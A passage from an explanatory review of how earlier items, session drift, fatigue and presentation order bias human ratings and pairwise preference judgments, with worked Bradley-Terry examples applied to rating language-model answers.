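
DeCarlo and Cross's own first experiment shows how the two pulls combine. Eight students each judged 200 tones in a session. When they had instructions to compare every tone with one fixed reference, the average coefficients were +0.572 for the present tone, −0.065 for the previous tone and +0.252 for the previous number. Suppose the previous tone had ten times the usual sound pressure, a difference of 20 decibels, so that its logarithm was higher by 1. If the student gave it the usual number for such a tone, the logarithm of that number was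 higher by 0.572. The effects on the next rating are:

- through the previous number, 0.252 × 0.572 = +0.144, which raises the rating by 39%
- through the previous tone, −0.065, which lowers it by 14%
- together, +0.079, which raises it by 20%

Overall, the next rating moves towards the previous tone, although the coefficient for the tone itself is negative. If the student had given the loud tone only an average number, that number would have no effect on the next rating, which would be 14% too low.

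DeCarlo and Cross warn against reading the negative coefficient as evidence of psychological contrast. It could arise even if the previous tone had no effect, as long as the listener's generosity lasted for a while. If a quarter of any excess in one number carried over to the next, the regression would have to measure that excess by subtracting the number expected for the previous tone from the number the listener gave. This would give the previous tone a coefficient of about −0.25 × 0.57, or −0.14. The actual coefficient, −0.065, is less negative. When DeCarlo and Cross fitted a model with lingering errors of this kind, the previous tone's coefficient was +0.084, a slight assimilation.

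The lingering errors might come from attention, motivation or memory. In rating data, a session effect would also produce them, for example if a rater was more generous all afternoon. In a regression on previous items and ratings, this can look like each item influencing the next.

Instructions made a large difference. The same eight students repeated the task, but were told to compare each tone with the one just before it. The share of the error that persisted to the next judgment rose from 0.28 to 0.56 on average, and it rose in seven of the eight students. The average number given to each loudness stayed about the same, so a check of average scores would have missed the change.

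Difficulty may also matter. In a 1979 experiment, Ward asked people to estimate the distance between two dots. When the dots were dimmer and shown more briefly, the coefficient of the previous number rose from 0.14 to 0.42, as if people relied more on their last answer when unsure. But the coefficient fell from 0.27 to 0.18 when people expressed the distance as a length of time instead of a number. If uncertainty does increase assimilation in rating work, it would most affect close calls between answers.

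### The gap between two dots

Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, used an equally simple task to measure how much earlier items distort ratings. Participants saw two dots and rated the gap between them on a 10-point scale. The researchers knew the true length of every gap, so they could measure the error in each rating, which they couldn't do with opinions of films. They ran two experiments with 76 participants each.

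They also balanced the sequences so that participants did not mostly see long gaps after long gaps or short gaps after short ones. Similar gaps in a row therefore could not fully explain why consecutive ratings resembled each other. Assimilation dominated, meaning that a gap tended to get a higher rating after a long gap than after a short one, and the influence reached back two or three trials.

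Mozer and colleagues corrected for the previous item's effect with methods based on theories of relative judgment, which reduced the error in the ratings by more than 20%. They found no slow drift, but each participant worked for only 10 to 15 minutes, so the experiments didn't test for drift over several hours.

The length of a gap is also a much simpler property than the quality of an answer. A rater can reread an answer, check a fact or consult the guidelines, any of which might weaken the influence of the last item. But quality has no physical measure, so the rater may depend even more on comparison with a recent answer. The dot experiments show assimilation in scores on a 10-point scale when the order is controlled, but the size of the effect could be quite different for text.

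### Ratings outside the laboratory

Gavin Potter, the Netflix contestant who built anchoring into his entry, expected to find the same inertia in film ratings. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, quotes an example from a *Wired* profile of Potter. Someone who has just seen three four-star films sees *Blade Runner*, which is slightly better, and gives it five. After a run of one-star films, the same person might give it only three or four. According to the profile, Potter found in the data that users who had recently given many above-average ratings tended to keep giving them.

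Potter didn't win, but Slee says the winning teams included similar patterns in their baselines. Like the Netflix day effects, such patterns can also come from a passing mood, a shared account or a run of films that suit the viewer's taste.

Vinson and colleagues looked for sequence effects in two much larger sets of everyday ratings, 2.2 million Yelp ratings of businesses and 4.2 million Amazon ratings of films and television. They ordered each reviewer's ratings chronologically and measured how far each one lay from the average of that reviewer's other ratings. They used the previous rating to predict that deviation, and repeated the analysis with ratings up to seven reviews back. They expected contrast, because giving stars resembles sorting into categories, and found it on both sites. The table gives the slopes as 99.9% confidence intervals, or as single values where both ends round to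 the same number.

| Reviews back | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 to −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.09 to −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.05 to −0.04 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −0.03 to −0.02 | −0.01 |

A slope of −0.16 means that each extra star in the previous rating goes with a next rating 0.16 stars lower, relative to the reviewer's average. A rating that follows a one-star review is therefore about two-thirds of a star higher, on this measure, than one that follows a five-star review. The previous rating explained only about 2–3% of the variation in how far ratings deviated from the reviewer's average. A one-star review raised the next rating by more than a five-star review lowered it. Vinson and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may simply reflect how high most ratings are, since four stars was the neutral point.

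They point out that the cause might be diners' behavior rather than their judgment. After a terrible meal, a diner may choose the next restaurant more carefully and end up at a better one, in which case the higher rating would be accurate.

Some of the contrast may also be an arithmetic artifact, because the previous rating is part of the average that the next rating is compared with. If a reviewer has written only two reviews, one of five stars and one of one star, the second rating is four stars below the average of the others when the five came first, and four stars above it when the one came first. Either order looks like contrast. The artifact shrinks as a reviewer writes more, but the 2.2 million Yelp ratings came from about 552,000 reviewers, or roughly four each. If everyone had written exactly four reviews, and every rating were an independent draw from the same distribution, the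 slope would be −1/3. Prolific reviewers and lasting differences between people make the artifact smaller than that, possibly about the size of the slope Vinson and colleagues found.

The same artifact could explain the fading, since only people with at least eight reviews contribute to the figures for seven reviews back, and the artifact is small for them. As a check, Vinson and colleagues shuffled the ratings within each reviewer and found no slope. But if the shuffle sometimes paired a rating with itself, those pairs would produce a positive slope that, on average, cancels the artifact's negative one. The Yelp and Amazon figures are therefore weak evidence for contrast in people's judgments.

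In records like these, we can't separate the previous item's influence on a rating from the order in which people came across the items. Runs of similar items look like assimilation, and a change of habits after a bad experience looks like contrast. So the opposite signs of Potter's pattern and the Yelp slopes don't show that diners and film viewers judge differently. Chat preference data has the same problem, because successive comparisons in one conversation share a topic and often a level of quality. The dot experiments avoided this problem by controlling the order of the items.

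### Ratings shown on the screen

A number on the page can also serve as the reference point for a judgment. Experiments with films and television show this more decisively than records of past ratings, because the researchers chose the number. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate some films again. Beside some of these films, the site displayed a predicted rating that the researchers had set above or below the user's original one. The new ratings moved towards the displayed prediction. The users had already formed and recorded an opinion of each film, so the number apparently changed either that opinion or how they expressed it.

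People might follow a prediction because they trust the system that made it, or because any number they see acts as an anchor. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, which reports three laboratory experiments, two with television programs and one with jokes. Participants saw a supposed recommendation, then gave their own rating immediately after watching or reading. Their ratings shifted toward the recommendation in proportion to how far the researchers had altered it. The effect also depended on how reliable participants believed the system to be, so seeing a number doesn't fully explain it.

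For people who rate language-model answers, the closest equivalent would be a score from an automatic grader or an earlier rater, shown before they give their own. A scale that opens at a default value might have a similar effect. DeCarlo and Cross guarded against this in an experiment where listeners adjusted the length of a line on a screen to match the loudness of a tone. They started the line at a random length each time and checked that the starting lengths were unrelated to the tones.

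## How ratings change over a session or a project

The previous item's influence fades within a few judgments, but other changes build up over an afternoon or a project. If scores fall between the first week and the sixth, the raters may have learned how good and how bad the answers get, become stricter, or grown tired. Distress from reading harmful content could also contribute. The cause matters because rest might relieve fatigue but wouldn't restore an earlier standard. The table shows the pattern each process should produce if the items come in random order.

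| Process | Average score | Spread of scores | Errors and effort | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the range | Little change, unless the rater's first guess about the range was wrong | Grows quickly, then settles | Fewer items in the wrong order | No change |
| Change in standards | Rises or falls | Little change | Little change | The shift remains |
| Fatigue | No fixed direction | Shrinks if the rater falls back on a favorite score | More errors, more repeated answers | Recovers |

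### Learning the range

A rater scoring the first item of a set doesn't yet know how it compares with the rest, so a cautious rater will start near the middle of the scale. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, tested this with circles of different sizes. Online workers saw five circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They knew how many circles to expect, earned more for accurate answers and could not go back. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two of the 240 workers, so every circle appeared equally often in every position.

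The average scores of the five circles were closest together when the circles appeared first, and spread out in later positions. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got somewhat higher ones. The larger circles scored higher even when they appeared first, so the workers had some idea of the range of sizes before they began. Wang and Pananjady suggest that this idea came from shapes in the instructions and from the size of the screen.

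Their model of the process is simple. If an item appears in position t and ranks r-th from the bottom among the items seen so far, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 is, on average,

score = r / (t + 1)

The first item always gets 1/2. The largest circle always ranks at the top of those seen so far, so it would get 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 or 0.83 in positions one to five. The smallest would get 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 or 0.17, and the middle one would average 0.50 in every position. The average of the whole set therefore stays the same while the gap between largest and smallest grows. In longer sets, the gap would reach 0.90 by the 20th item and 0.98 by the 100th, so most of the learning happens early. Wang and Pananjady also prove that this rule gives the smallest squared error for a rater who knows nothing about the items to come, so even a careful rater can produce bunched early scores.

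Raters can also seem to become stricter when they are only learning the range of what they are rating. In a second experiment, 25 workers rated the five largest of ten circles in random order on a scale of 1 to 10, then rated the same five again in a new random order. Their average rating fell from 7.94 to 6.78. Another 25 workers, who had seen the five smallest circles first, gave the same large ones an average of 8.99. The first group's ratings fell because the workers had discovered that most of the circles were large, but an analyst with data from only that group might conclude that they had become stricter by more than a point.

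The shifting scale can reverse the order of two items. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. The scores of 40 workers put the first and last circles in the wrong order. Of the 25 who correctly remembered which of the two was larger, 16 had still scored them in the wrong order.

The instructions told workers to judge each circle relative to the set, which makes such effects more likely than guidelines that define each score would. Wang and Pananjady expect these effects to be less of a problem where graders work full time on thousands of similar essays, because they come to know the range well. A rater who has made thousands of comparisons should also know the range well. But a new model's answers can change the range, and in the Anthropic project described earlier, new models arrived about once a week.

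People who label text for machine learning also need time to adjust. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that the time spent on each tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. Familiarity with the screen and instructions could explain this, as could knowledge of the range.

### Changes in standards

Some of the best evidence on changing standards comes from medical schools. In a clinical exam, students move between stations, and the examiner at each station scores one student after another. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three earlier studies of drift in such exams, which disagree about its direction. In one, scores rose by 0.88% per station, or nearly 9% over a ten-station exam. In another, they fell by about 3% between the first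 and last groups of students. The third found no general trend, though scores fell at one of its 12 stations. None could rule out that the students themselves had performed differently, for example because they had warmed up.

Yeates and colleagues could rule this out because their examiners had scored videos of the same students at different points in the session. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when they came among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. The 1.3-point difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation, but nearly a quarter of the performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a shift of that size to change the result.

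The evidence is less firm than this comparison suggests, because it comes from 157 scores by 38 examiners in a single exam. Across all the scores, including those of live students, the trend was only −0.06 points per student and not statistically significant. Yeates and colleagues think differences between students may have hidden the effect. They also looked for a contrast effect and found none. The videos averaged 19.5 after strong students and 18.9 after weak ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments with clinical assessors had found a contrast effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

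The videos show that the examiners' scoring changed, but not why. Yeates and colleagues mention fatigue, and suggest that examiners may need to see several students before they feel confident enough to give low marks. If they do, part of the apparent drift would come from examiners learning the range of student performance.

Few projects can insert the same video at different times, so researchers usually estimate changes in severity with a statistical model. A fall in one rater's average could mean stricter rating or worse essays, but if other raters have scored the same essays, their scores can separate the two. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each essay writer an ability θ and each rater a separate severity β for every day. The model compares the chance P_k of a score k with the chance of the score just below it:

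ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (θ − β − d_k)

The term d_k describes how reluctant this rater is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. A rise in β lowers the chance of the higher score at every step of the scale. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and severities that make the observed scores most probable while staying close to some prior assumptions. One assumption is that a rater's severity today is close to yesterday's, and the model estimates how close for each rater. When a rater has scored few essays on a given day, the scores from neighboring days therefore help to estimate that day's severity.

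Uto had ten raters each score the same 134 essays from 1 to 5 over four days, in random order. Severity is measured on the same scale as the writers' ability, which has a standard deviation of 1. Most raters' severity shifted by less than 0.2. Rater 6 became more lenient, moving from 0.44 on the first day to −0.02 on the third. Rater 4 changed the most, with daily severities of −0.58, −0.94, −0.56 and −0.36. If an essay was equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from this rater on the second day, then on the fourth day it would have had only a 27% chance of the 4, given that it got one of those two scores. Uto also told three extra raters to become stricter, to become more lenient or to alternate from day to day, and the model's severity estimates showed all three patterns.

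Each rater scored only about 34 essays a day, so the smaller shifts could be noise. Rater 4's severity also fell before it rose, which fits a series of day effects about as well as it fits drift. Lasting differences between raters were larger than most of the changes. On the first day, severities ranged from −0.94 to 0.44, a gap of 1.38. In clinical exams, Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, found that differences between examiners accounted for about 16% of the variation in detailed scores and 8% in overall grades, across 442 sittings of one exam. In the Netflix ratings, too, a user's general harshness mattered much more than slow drift.

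A sudden change in ratings between batches can look like gradual drift over a whole project. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled examples of antithesis in research papers, such as sentences that open with "Rather than", and marked the ones they found annoying. The second annotator's use of the "annoying" label rose over the whole project, but the rate was flat within each of the two batches and jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between them, at least for the papers from 2026. The annotator labeled the batches on different days, and the researchers analyzed the first batch before the second began. Two batches are too few to tell whether the jump was a day effect or a lasting change of standard, perhaps prompted by the analysis.

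The researchers had also hidden 80 repeated items among the rest. The second annotator gave 67 of them the same label both times, a test-retest agreement of 84%, and the first annotator did so for 61, or 76%. This check could hardly have detected the jump, because so few items were annoying. The second annotator changed two repeats to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to another label, which could easily happen by chance.

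### Fatigue

The largest study of long-term annotation found almost no decline in quality. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers described parts of images, others wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked those answers. The researchers concentrated on people who had done at least 100 tasks. The typical worker in this group had spent about 23 hours on descriptions, 15 on questions or 6 on checking. They measured accuracy by the majority vote of other workers:

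| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The only hint of lower effort was that descriptions became slightly more repetitive, as the share of unique word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. Individual workers were so consistent that their average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

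The workers Hata and colleagues studied could stop whenever they felt tired, which contracted raters with a quota may not be able to do. The study also measured time as a share of each worker's whole period on the task, often several weeks, so if workers tired every afternoon and recovered overnight, the tired and fresh hours would largely average out. The tasks mostly had right answers, and a rater's idea of a good answer could change a great deal without producing the kind of errors the study counted.

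Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, working in seven batches of 500 over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop between the fourth and fifth.

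Abdulmumin and colleagues think part of the reason is that two of the students were labeling without paying close attention. Their evidence is that the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But run length also depends on how common each label is. A random sequence with the final dataset's label shares would have an average run of about 1.6, and one with shares of 55%, 35% and 10% would have an average of about 1.8. Longer runs could therefore mean that the students had started to use "neutral" more often, which would be a change in standards rather than a lapse of attention.

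The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students had labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a frame of mind and have had less chance to change their criteria. Speed did not explain the fall in agreement. The students' typical time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was steady.

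However, the long gaps came mostly in the late batches, when coursework had also piled up, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the other changes by then. Three people who reach the same tweet within a minute must also be moving through the list at the same pace. They may have been in the same room and discussed the hard cases, although the software did not show them one another's labels. The study shows that agreement can collapse within a few months, but not whether the students were tired, had drifted in different directions or had stopped working together.

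### Poor documents and the threshold for relevance

People who build search engines pay assessors to judge whether documents are relevant to a query, and have worried for decades that the order of the documents affects those judgments. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes a 1988 experiment in which Eisenberg and Barry gave people 15 document descriptions in rising or falling order of relevance. The participants avoided extreme scores at the start, as if saving them for later, much like the workers who judged circles. In 2004, Huang and Wang varied the number of documents and found order effects with 15 to 60 of them but not with 5 or 75. They guessed that people who read 75 documents were too tired to judge carefully.

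Scholer and colleagues tested the influence of early documents more directly in 2013. Their assessors judged 48 documents on a topic, using a four-point scale. The first 20 were mostly of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the researchers compared the groups' scores for the remaining 28. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports that assessors who had started with poor documents tended to score the later ones higher, apparently because they had lowered their threshold for relevance. The experiment covered only three topics, but a laboratory study by Roegiest and Cormack (2016), *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had a similar result. Assessors judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the other documents came from a random or borderline selection, but only 42% when the researchers had picked the others for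 their likely relevance.

Sakai and colleagues compared two orders on a much larger scale. They collected eight judgments for each of 32,375 pairs of a topic and a document, four from assessors who saw the most promising documents first and four from assessors who saw them in random order. Agreement between assessors hardly differed between the two conditions, but a check of agreement would miss a threshold that moves in the same way for everyone. The order did affect the judgments. When the researchers used them to rank search engines, rankings from different conditions could differ considerably more than rankings from the same condition. Putting promising documents first tended to favor documents that many search engines had ranked highly.

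### Order effects in labels for machine learning

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored texts for how subjective they were. One annotator noticed a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt inclined to score the next ones lower than usual. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such shifts could explain some of the disagreement between them, but the researchers did not test this. They cite Beck and colleagues (2024), who found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language, and Toker and colleagues (2024), who studied sentiment in product reviews.

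*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) measured the influence of the previous label in several existing datasets. It predicted each label from the worker's previous one, using an expert's answer to control for the correct label. In one task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second, which of two events had happened first. In both, workers were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it. Among those who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving that answer again were about 16% lower in the first task and 43% lower in the second. This may be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one answer makes the other one due.

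When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, Mathur and colleagues found assimilation instead. A translation tended to get a higher score after a good translation than after a bad one. The direction of the effect thus changed with the type of response, as it often does in laboratory tasks. A third task, rating the emotions in news headlines, showed no significant effect once the researchers excluded workers who disagreed strongly with the experts. That dataset was small, and workers rated seven qualities per headline, so six other ratings separated two judgments of the same quality.

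In the translation task, the effect weakened with practice. Workers scored batches of 100 translations. Among reliable workers, each extra point on the previous score was associated with 0.044 extra points on the next in the first third of the batch, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the workers were still calibrating their scale at the start. Among workers whose scores failed quality checks, the effect was much stronger, at about 0.19 overall, and did not decline.

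The coefficients for reliable workers probably understate the problem. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from at least 15 workers as the control. All the workers on a batch saw the translations in the same order, so any shift they shared was part of that average, and the regression could not detect it. In a direct comparison, translations that followed a low-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-scoring one, while a coefficient of 0.03 would predict a gap of only about 0.07.

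Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, again because the workers all saw the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues did not expect this to distort comparisons between translation systems, since each system's output appeared at random positions and the errors should cancel over many sentences. They were more concerned about the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic measures of translation quality.

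## What pairwise comparison removes and what it leaves

Netflix subscribers, medical examiners and translation workers all scored items one at a time. A rater who compares two answers to the same prompt brings the same mood and recent memories to both, so any shift that changes both scores equally should not affect the choice.

### Subtracting one rating from the other

Koren's baseline for film ratings contains a day shift and a scale factor. With a third term for carry-over from the previous item, a rater's impression of one answer becomes:

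rating = d + c · q + h

Here q is the answer's quality, d is the rater's shift that day, c is the scale factor, and h is the carry-over, which can raise or lower the rating. Suppose the rater judges answers A and B together and prefers the one with the higher rating. The choice then depends on the difference:

(d + c · q_A + h) − (d + c · q_B + h) = c · (q_A − q_B)

Pairwise comparison removes the day shift and the carry-over because each moves both ratings by the same amount. If A has a quality of 3.5 and B has 2.5, a generous mood might add 0.4 to both ratings, and a superb answer just before might take 0.2 off both. The ratings become 3.7 and 2.7, so the gap is still 1. Slow drift also cancels, because a rater's standards hardly change in the few minutes that one comparison takes. Differences in scale remain. In Koren's baseline for film ratings, the day terms lowered the prediction error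 more than twice as much as the scale factor did. If ratings of answers behave like ratings of films, the day shift is a larger problem than the scale differences that remain.

The carry-over cancels only if it affects both answers equally. The rater reads one answer straight after the previous pair and the other a minute later, so the carry-over may affect the first more. If the superb answer lowers A's score by 0.2 but B's by only 0.1, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.9.

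### A compressed scale

Pairwise comparison doesn't remove a rater's scale factor, because the factor multiplies the quality gap between the two answers. In the Bradley–Terry formula, when the gap is 1 and the scale factor is 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing the better answer. At a factor of 0.5, the rater perceives a gap of 0.5 and the chance falls to 62%. The better answer is still more likely to be chosen at any positive scale factor, but a smaller factor makes the rater choose the worse one more often. A tired rater who chooses more randomly would produce the same labels, so the choices alone can't show whether the rater's scale shrank or their choices became more random.

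Economists face this problem in choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options such as policies with different costs. *Learning how to choose* explains that people are still learning the task and their own preferences at the start, so their first choices should be more random than later ones. Some researchers therefore begin with a practice choice, but the costs it mentions may anchor the choices that follow. A worked example at the top of a rater's guidelines might also anchor the rater's choices.

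### A preference for one side

Side bias adds to the difference between the ratings and so can't cancel. The statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to include it. Give the first answer the score a and the second the score b:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + β))

A positive β favors the first answer, a negative β favors the second, and a β of zero reduces the model to the ordinary one. Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. Davidson and Beaver wrote it as a multiplier on the first competitor's strength, which becomes an added term on the logarithmic scale of the scores. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a benefit of this form is that the size of the order effect does not depend on the competitors' abilities.

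With a β of 0.2, a rater picks the first of two equal answers 55% of the time. If one answer is better by 1, the rater picks it 77% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second. Showing each answer first in half the comparisons brings the average to 72.9%, close to the unbiased 73.1%. Random order works less well against a strong bias. With a β of 2, the rater picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first but only 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, the same as for an unbiased rater and a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. Random order stops side bias from favoring any particular answer, but the bias still makes the answers look more alike than they are.

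The same term now appears in work on language models as judges. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model compare documents such as cover letters and name the features on which they differed. Their model uses a single β for every feature, although a judge might favour the first document on fluency but not on experience. They found that this simplification barely changed the scores when the order was random.

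### The side chosen last

A rater who has just picked the left answer may be more likely to pick the left again, or to switch to the right because it seems due. This sequence effect acts on the choice itself, so subtracting one answer's rating from the other's can't remove it. It works like a side bias whose direction depends on the previous choice.

Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020), in *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, measured the tendency to repeat the previous choice in 34 people. In each trial, participants saw two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and judged which cloud's dots moved more uniformly. A regression estimated the effect of the previous choice at 0.25 on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. With no difference between the clouds, a participant would repeat the previous choice 56% of the time. If a rater of language-model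 answers had the same tendency, an answer with a score 1 point higher than the other's would win 78% of the time on the side the rater had just chosen and 68% on the other side.

Simply counting repeated choices would have missed the effect. Participants repeated their last choice 50.6% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance, because their choices also shifted away from what the previous clouds had shown, offsetting the effect. This shift was larger when the difference between the previous clouds had been obvious. The coefficients imply that, at average speed and confidence, participants who had just made an easy and correct judgment would repeat it less than 40% of the time when the next two options were equal. DeCarlo and Cross found similar opposing effects of the last tone and the last number in their regressions.

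People also differ in how their last choice affects their next one. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, analyzed six experiments on simple judgments of sights and sounds. They classed 95 participants as tending to repeat their last choice and 30 as tending to switch. Another 68 tended to repeat after correct choices and switch after errors, or the reverse. The average effect across a pool of raters could therefore be close to zero even if most raters' choices were influenced by their previous ones.

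Participants in these tasks chose between two fixed categories, such as "more" and "less", whereas left and right have no lasting meaning for a rater whose answers appear on random sides. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* describes an experiment that separated the judgment from the button used to report it, and people tended to repeat the judgment. A rater might likewise repeat a verdict such as "the shorter one is better" more readily than a choice of side. Random placement would not prevent this, because the rater would favor the shorter answer on whichever side it appeared.

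### Criteria carried over from the previous prompt

Quality has so far been a single number, but a rater has to weigh several criteria. Suppose A is more helpful than B by 1 point and B is safer than A by 0.5. If both criteria have a weight of 1, A leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of the time. Now suppose the previous prompt asked about a drug overdose and the rater still has danger in mind. If the weight on safety doubles, A and B are each chosen half the time. If it triples, B leads by 0.5 and A wins only 38% of the time.

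A changed weight can therefore reverse a preference, which a changed scale factor cannot do. Swapping the sides doesn't remove this effect, since the safer answer gets the extra weight on either side. The same could happen with length, if a run of rambling answers makes a rater impatient with the longer answer in the next pair.

Economists have good evidence that earlier questions affect later choices. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* describes an online survey about climate policy that began with questions about people's attitudes. The order of those questions could change both how people felt about particular features of a policy and how much they were willing to pay. In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose repeatedly between improvements to their tap water.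 They tested for effects of a choice's position in the series and of the particular choices before it, and found robust evidence of order effects. Showing people all the choices in advance changed the pattern but did not eliminate it. Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, also found that the specific order of the tasks had an effect beyond that of position in the series.

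The people in these studies were choosing, not scoring, so choice clearly doesn't prevent sequence effects in general. But the options usually had a price, and a price seen earlier is an obvious anchor, whereas language-model answers have no price. The Netflix contestants also found that accounting for daily changes in taste improved their predictions very little once they had allowed for daily changes in generosity. However, their models could not have detected a change of criteria from one film to the next, which is the kind of change a preceding prompt would cause.

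### The second answer against the first

The subtraction assumed that the rater forms an impression of each answer separately. In practice, the first answer may serve as the reference point for the second, so that a brilliant first answer makes a decent second one look poor. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, describe a model of comparison that allows for this. Each item gets its own weight, and the rater also holds a reference level R, a sense of what is normal that comes largely from earlier items. In simplified form, the perceived difference is:

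difference = s₁ · (q₁ − R) − s₂ · (q₂ − R)

When the weights s₁ and s₂ are both 1, R cancels and the formula reduces to subtraction. Contrast gives the first answer extra weight, because its quality counts once in its own favor and again by making the second look worse. Suppose s₁ is 1.2 and s₂ is 1. If both answers are 2 points better than normal, the difference is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 and the rater picks the first 60% of the time. If both are 2 points worse than normal, the difference is −0.4 and the rater picks the second 60% of the time. Which of two equally good answers the rater favors therefore depends on whether both are better or worse than normal.

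Earlier items still affect the choice through R, the rater's idea of a normal answer. For example, the first of two equally good answers might win 55% of the time when both are 1 point above R. If a run of poor answers lowers R by 1 point, the first might then win 60% of the time. A constant β can't describe this change, and the side bias may average zero if good and bad pairs are equally common. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model so that the advantage of going first can vary with the competitors' strength, as it may for White in chess.

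Hellström and colleagues tested their model on students who judged which of two brief intervals lasted longer. In one experiment they changed the reference level by mixing two standard lengths in the same block of trials, and the order effect shifted as the model predicted. In most such research the second item has more weight, which would reverse the signs in the example. The intervals lasted about a second or less and had ended before the students judged them. A rater can scroll back to the first answer, which should weaken such effects, though a rater in a hurry may not.

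The content of the two answers can also determine which position has the advantage. People comparing two options tend to ignore the options' shared features and concentrate on those that only one has. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, describes earlier findings that the second option's unique features count for more. If two answers were both accurate but each had its own flaw, the second answer's flaw would weigh more and the first would tend to win. If they shared the same flaws and each had its own strength, the second would tend to win. Hodges had students compare college courses and candidates for student government, and found that the effect shrank when they listed reasons before rating the options. Asking raters to write a justification before they decide might therefore reduce the effect.

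### Pairs built from separate scores

The day shift cancels only if one rater judges both answers under the same conditions. Developers who turn single scores into pairs may not meet that requirement. If a rater scores A on one day and B on another, each score has its own shift, scale factor and carry-over:

(d₁ + c₁ · q_A + h₁) − (d₂ + c₂ · q_B + h₂)

Suppose A has a quality of 3.5 and B has 3.0, the scale factors are 1 and there is no carry-over. The rater scores A on a harsh day, with a shift of −0.4, and B on a generous one, with a shift of +0.4. The scores are 3.1 and 3.4, so B is ahead by 0.3 in the dataset even though A was better by 0.5. If the scale allows only whole numbers, both scores round to 3 and the pair looks like a tie.

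How often this happens depends on the size of the shifts. If they are independent from day to day and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, they reverse a gap of 0.5 in about 19% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.16, the daily shift that would account for Koren's gain in accuracy, they reverse it in only about 1%. The real shifts in the Netflix data were probably larger than that.

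When different raters score the two answers in a pair, their lasting differences in harshness also affect the gap between the scores. In the Netflix ratings, these differences mattered far more than daily shifts. A developer can subtract each rater's average, but that doesn't remove daily shifts or differences in scale. Suppose two answers are equally good, both 1 point above average. A rater with a scale factor of 1 scores the first answer 1 point above the rater's own average, and a rater with a factor of 0.5 scores the second only half a point above. The adjusted scores then differ by half a point, even though the answers are equally good.

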